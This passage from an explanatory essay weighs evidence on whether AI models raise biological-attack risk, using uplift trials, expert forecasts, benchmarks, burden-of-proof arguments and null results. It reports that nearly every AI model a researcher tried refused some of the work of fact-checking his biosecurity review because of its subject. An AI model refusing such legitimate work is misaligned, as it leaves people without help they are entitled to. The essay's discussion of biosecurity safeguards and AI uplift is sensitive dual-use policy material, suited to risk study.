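The formula's result also depends heavily on which trial supplies the uplift. If the share is a quarter, the 1.42-fold estimate from Hong and colleagues implies 11% more risk, while the 4.16-fold estimate from Zhang and colleagues, whose novices worked only on computers, implies 79% more.

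The respondents did not expect a large uplift soon. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. They had overestimated the 2025 models, but Parry and colleagues note that benchmark scores have generally risen faster than forecasters expected.

Defences can also weaken the link between uplift and risk. In a 2025 Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI gained several hypothetical abilities. FRI's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports an expert median of 1.25% if AI let half of all non-experts make influenza. The median fell to 0.4%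 if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Depending on defences, the same uplift could raise the risk to about four times the baseline or to only a third above it.

The 1.25% is close to the 1.3% in the later study, but this is weak confirmation because the same institute ran both surveys and asked similar kinds of people.

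### Expert guesses about rare events

All these estimates depend mostly on judgement. In the first FRI survey on the Active Site trial, the middle half of respondents gave outbreak risks from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed considerably in the second survey, after respondents had seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts. This may be because they learned something or because they moved towards the group.

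It is hard to find out who is right. The chance of ten years without an outbreak is 97% if the true risk is 0.3% a year and 93% if it is 0.7%, so a quiet decade would barely favour the lower estimate. A single forecast can be just as hard to test even when the event is thought likely. Righetti mentions a 2005 survey in which experts saw a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years, an estimate that neither an attack nor its absence could have proved wrong.

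Forecasters' records on other questions give some indirect evidence. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts that 169 people made in 2022. On 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. This is a reason not to dismiss either group, but accuracy on events within three years is weak evidence of skill at estimating the chance of a pandemic.

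Combining good estimates can also produce a wrong total. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that they don't model how the number of attackers varies with the chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more people. Suppose there are equally likely to be ten attackers with a 1% chance of success each or 30 with a 3% chance each. Multiplying the average number of attackers (20) by the average chance (2%) gives 0.4 expected successes, but the correct figure is 0.5 because the larger number of attackers goes with the higher chance. The researchers also warn that their method probably underestimates the total when a few extreme events cause most of the harm, as they would with pandemics.

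Risk estimates are easier to check in cybersecurity because attacks are frequent. One of SaferAI's risk models predicts that once AI can solve nearly all of the BountyBench benchmark, each criminal group will carry out many more attacks that combine ransomware with the threat to publish stolen data. Security companies should be able to see an increase that large, but they would struggle to attribute it to a particular model, since AI and its users change at the same time. In biology, the best available check is probably to have experts predict the results of trials, as FRI did, but this tests only their estimates of uplift.

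### Benchmark scores

SaferAI relies on benchmarks because anyone can run them cheaply on every new model, while a trial's results apply only to the models it used. But a benchmark score measures at most part of P, the chance of success. It doesn't measure how many people want to attack, how often they would try or how much damage they would do.

Low scores used to be reassuring because a model that knew much less virology than virologists was unlikely to be a good laboratory coach. Righetti notes in his essay for METR (2026) that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet a few months later, access to o3 and similar models did not significantly increase the share of Active Site's novices who completed the core tasks. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of danger than a low score was of safety, and developers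 can no longer rely on low scores as reassurance.

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review of what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has spent about 15 years in or near biodefence, began the review as a primer for new members of his laboratory. It draws on hundreds of papers, including benchmarks, uplift trials and studies of DNA screening.

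Some recent work tries to narrow the gap between test results and real-world risk. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) estimated statistically how difficult each test task is and how well it separates stronger models from weaker ones. They found that many tasks were no longer informative, and that recent models had improved most on difficult tasks that, in theory, matter for real-world risks. That makes the latest gains more worrying than a rise in the average score would suggest, but the connection to real attacks is still theoretical.

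Two OpenAI tests are closer to real research than an examination is, but neither includes a novice who has to act on a model's advice. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in November 2026, partly because existing benchmarks use charts and images selected for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work. The other test, which Turner describes in his post on GPT-6.2, asks a model to predict whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. It uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model can't have memorised the answers.

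Even a perfect benchmark would leave the baseline uncertain. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) reports that experts consider uplift hard to quantify because biological data are uncertain, environments differ and tacit knowledge plays a role.

### The burden of proof

When the estimates are this uncertain, a decision may depend on who bears the burden of proof. Some researchers want evidence of marginal risk before anyone restricts a model. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue that without a sound threat model, nobody can say with confidence whether AI increases biological risk, and they call for more rigorous evidence.

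This position has a good case behind it. Almost any general-purpose tool could play a part in some imagined attack, and no developer can prove that nobody will ever misuse its model. Restrictions also cause immediate problems, many of them for people who mean no harm. Turner asked AI agents to check the facts in his review, but nearly every model he tried refused some of the work because of the subject, and he eventually did it himself. Predictions of danger can also be too high. A restriction based on the median forecast for Active Site's trial would have assumed that AI more than doubled novices' success, which the trial did not find.

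Others want evidence of safety before release, as regulators require for medicines and aircraft. The developer knows the model best and profits from it, so it is reasonable to expect it to pay for the tests. Evidence of harm may also come too late, because large trials are slow and there might be no clear proof that a model can help cause a pandemic until one has happened. Jia and colleagues think people rely too much on attackers' inexperience, which is also a safeguard that no one controls.

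Righetti argues in the METR essay that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. Safeguards take time to build, and the filters that block dangerous requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop. Using the filters early also lets a company reduce the number of harmless scientific questions they block.

Either demand can be impossible to meet if taken literally. Proof of harm may not be available in time, and no test can prove that a model carries no risk. Aircraft makers can meet a safety standard because regulators specify an acceptable failure rate and engineers have extensive data on failures. Nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted biological attacks.

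A more workable approach is to ask for stronger evidence when a restriction costs more. Suppose a suspected uplift, if real, would raise the yearly chance of a $1 trillion outbreak from 0.3% to 0.7%. That would add $4 billion a year in expected losses. A filter that removed this risk for $40 million a year would be worth having if the chance that the uplift was real exceeded 1%. Delaying the model for a year at a cost of $2 billion would be worthwhile only if that chance exceeded 50%.

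The required chance is lower for decisions that a developer can't reverse. If releasing an open-weight model would add the same risk for five years, the possible loss would be $20 billion, and spending $2 billion to prevent it would make sense if the chance were above 10%. These amounts are invented, and a real calculation would also include the model's benefits to defenders and patients. But they show why weak evidence can be enough to justify a cheap filter but not a ban.

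### What a null result can support

This argument often relies heavily on a null result, meaning that a trial found no statistically significant difference. How strongly a null result supports the argument depends on the size of effect the trial could have detected. Active Site's trial would probably have missed a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, but it had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

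Suppose someone thought beforehand that AI was equally likely to double the odds or to have no effect. A null result would occur 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds and about 95% of the time if it had no effect. After a null result, the probability of a doubling would fall from 50% to 40%. If the two possibilities were instead a tripling and no effect, the probability of a tripling would fall from 50% to 22%. The nearly equal counts in the two groups are somewhat stronger evidence against a large effect than the lack of statistical significance alone.

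Very small trials can miss a dangerous uplift. If 11% of graduates could do a task with AI, as in Righetti's scenario, a trial with ten AI users would have a 31% chance that none would succeed. With 77 users, the size of Active Site's AI group, that chance would be about one in 8,000.

Active Site's result is therefore evidence against a fivefold uplift from mid-2025 models, but not against a small one. If a quarter of the risk passes through the step, the interval for a typical task is consistent with anything from a 7% fall in total risk to a 40% rise. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate the worst case, or what people could do with better tools built around the models.

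Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models gave better advice than earlier ones, which suggests that a null result can also become outdated. The trial is some reason to think that withholding the 2025 models from novices would have prevented little harm, but it is a poor argument for releasing a model in late 2026 without safeguards.
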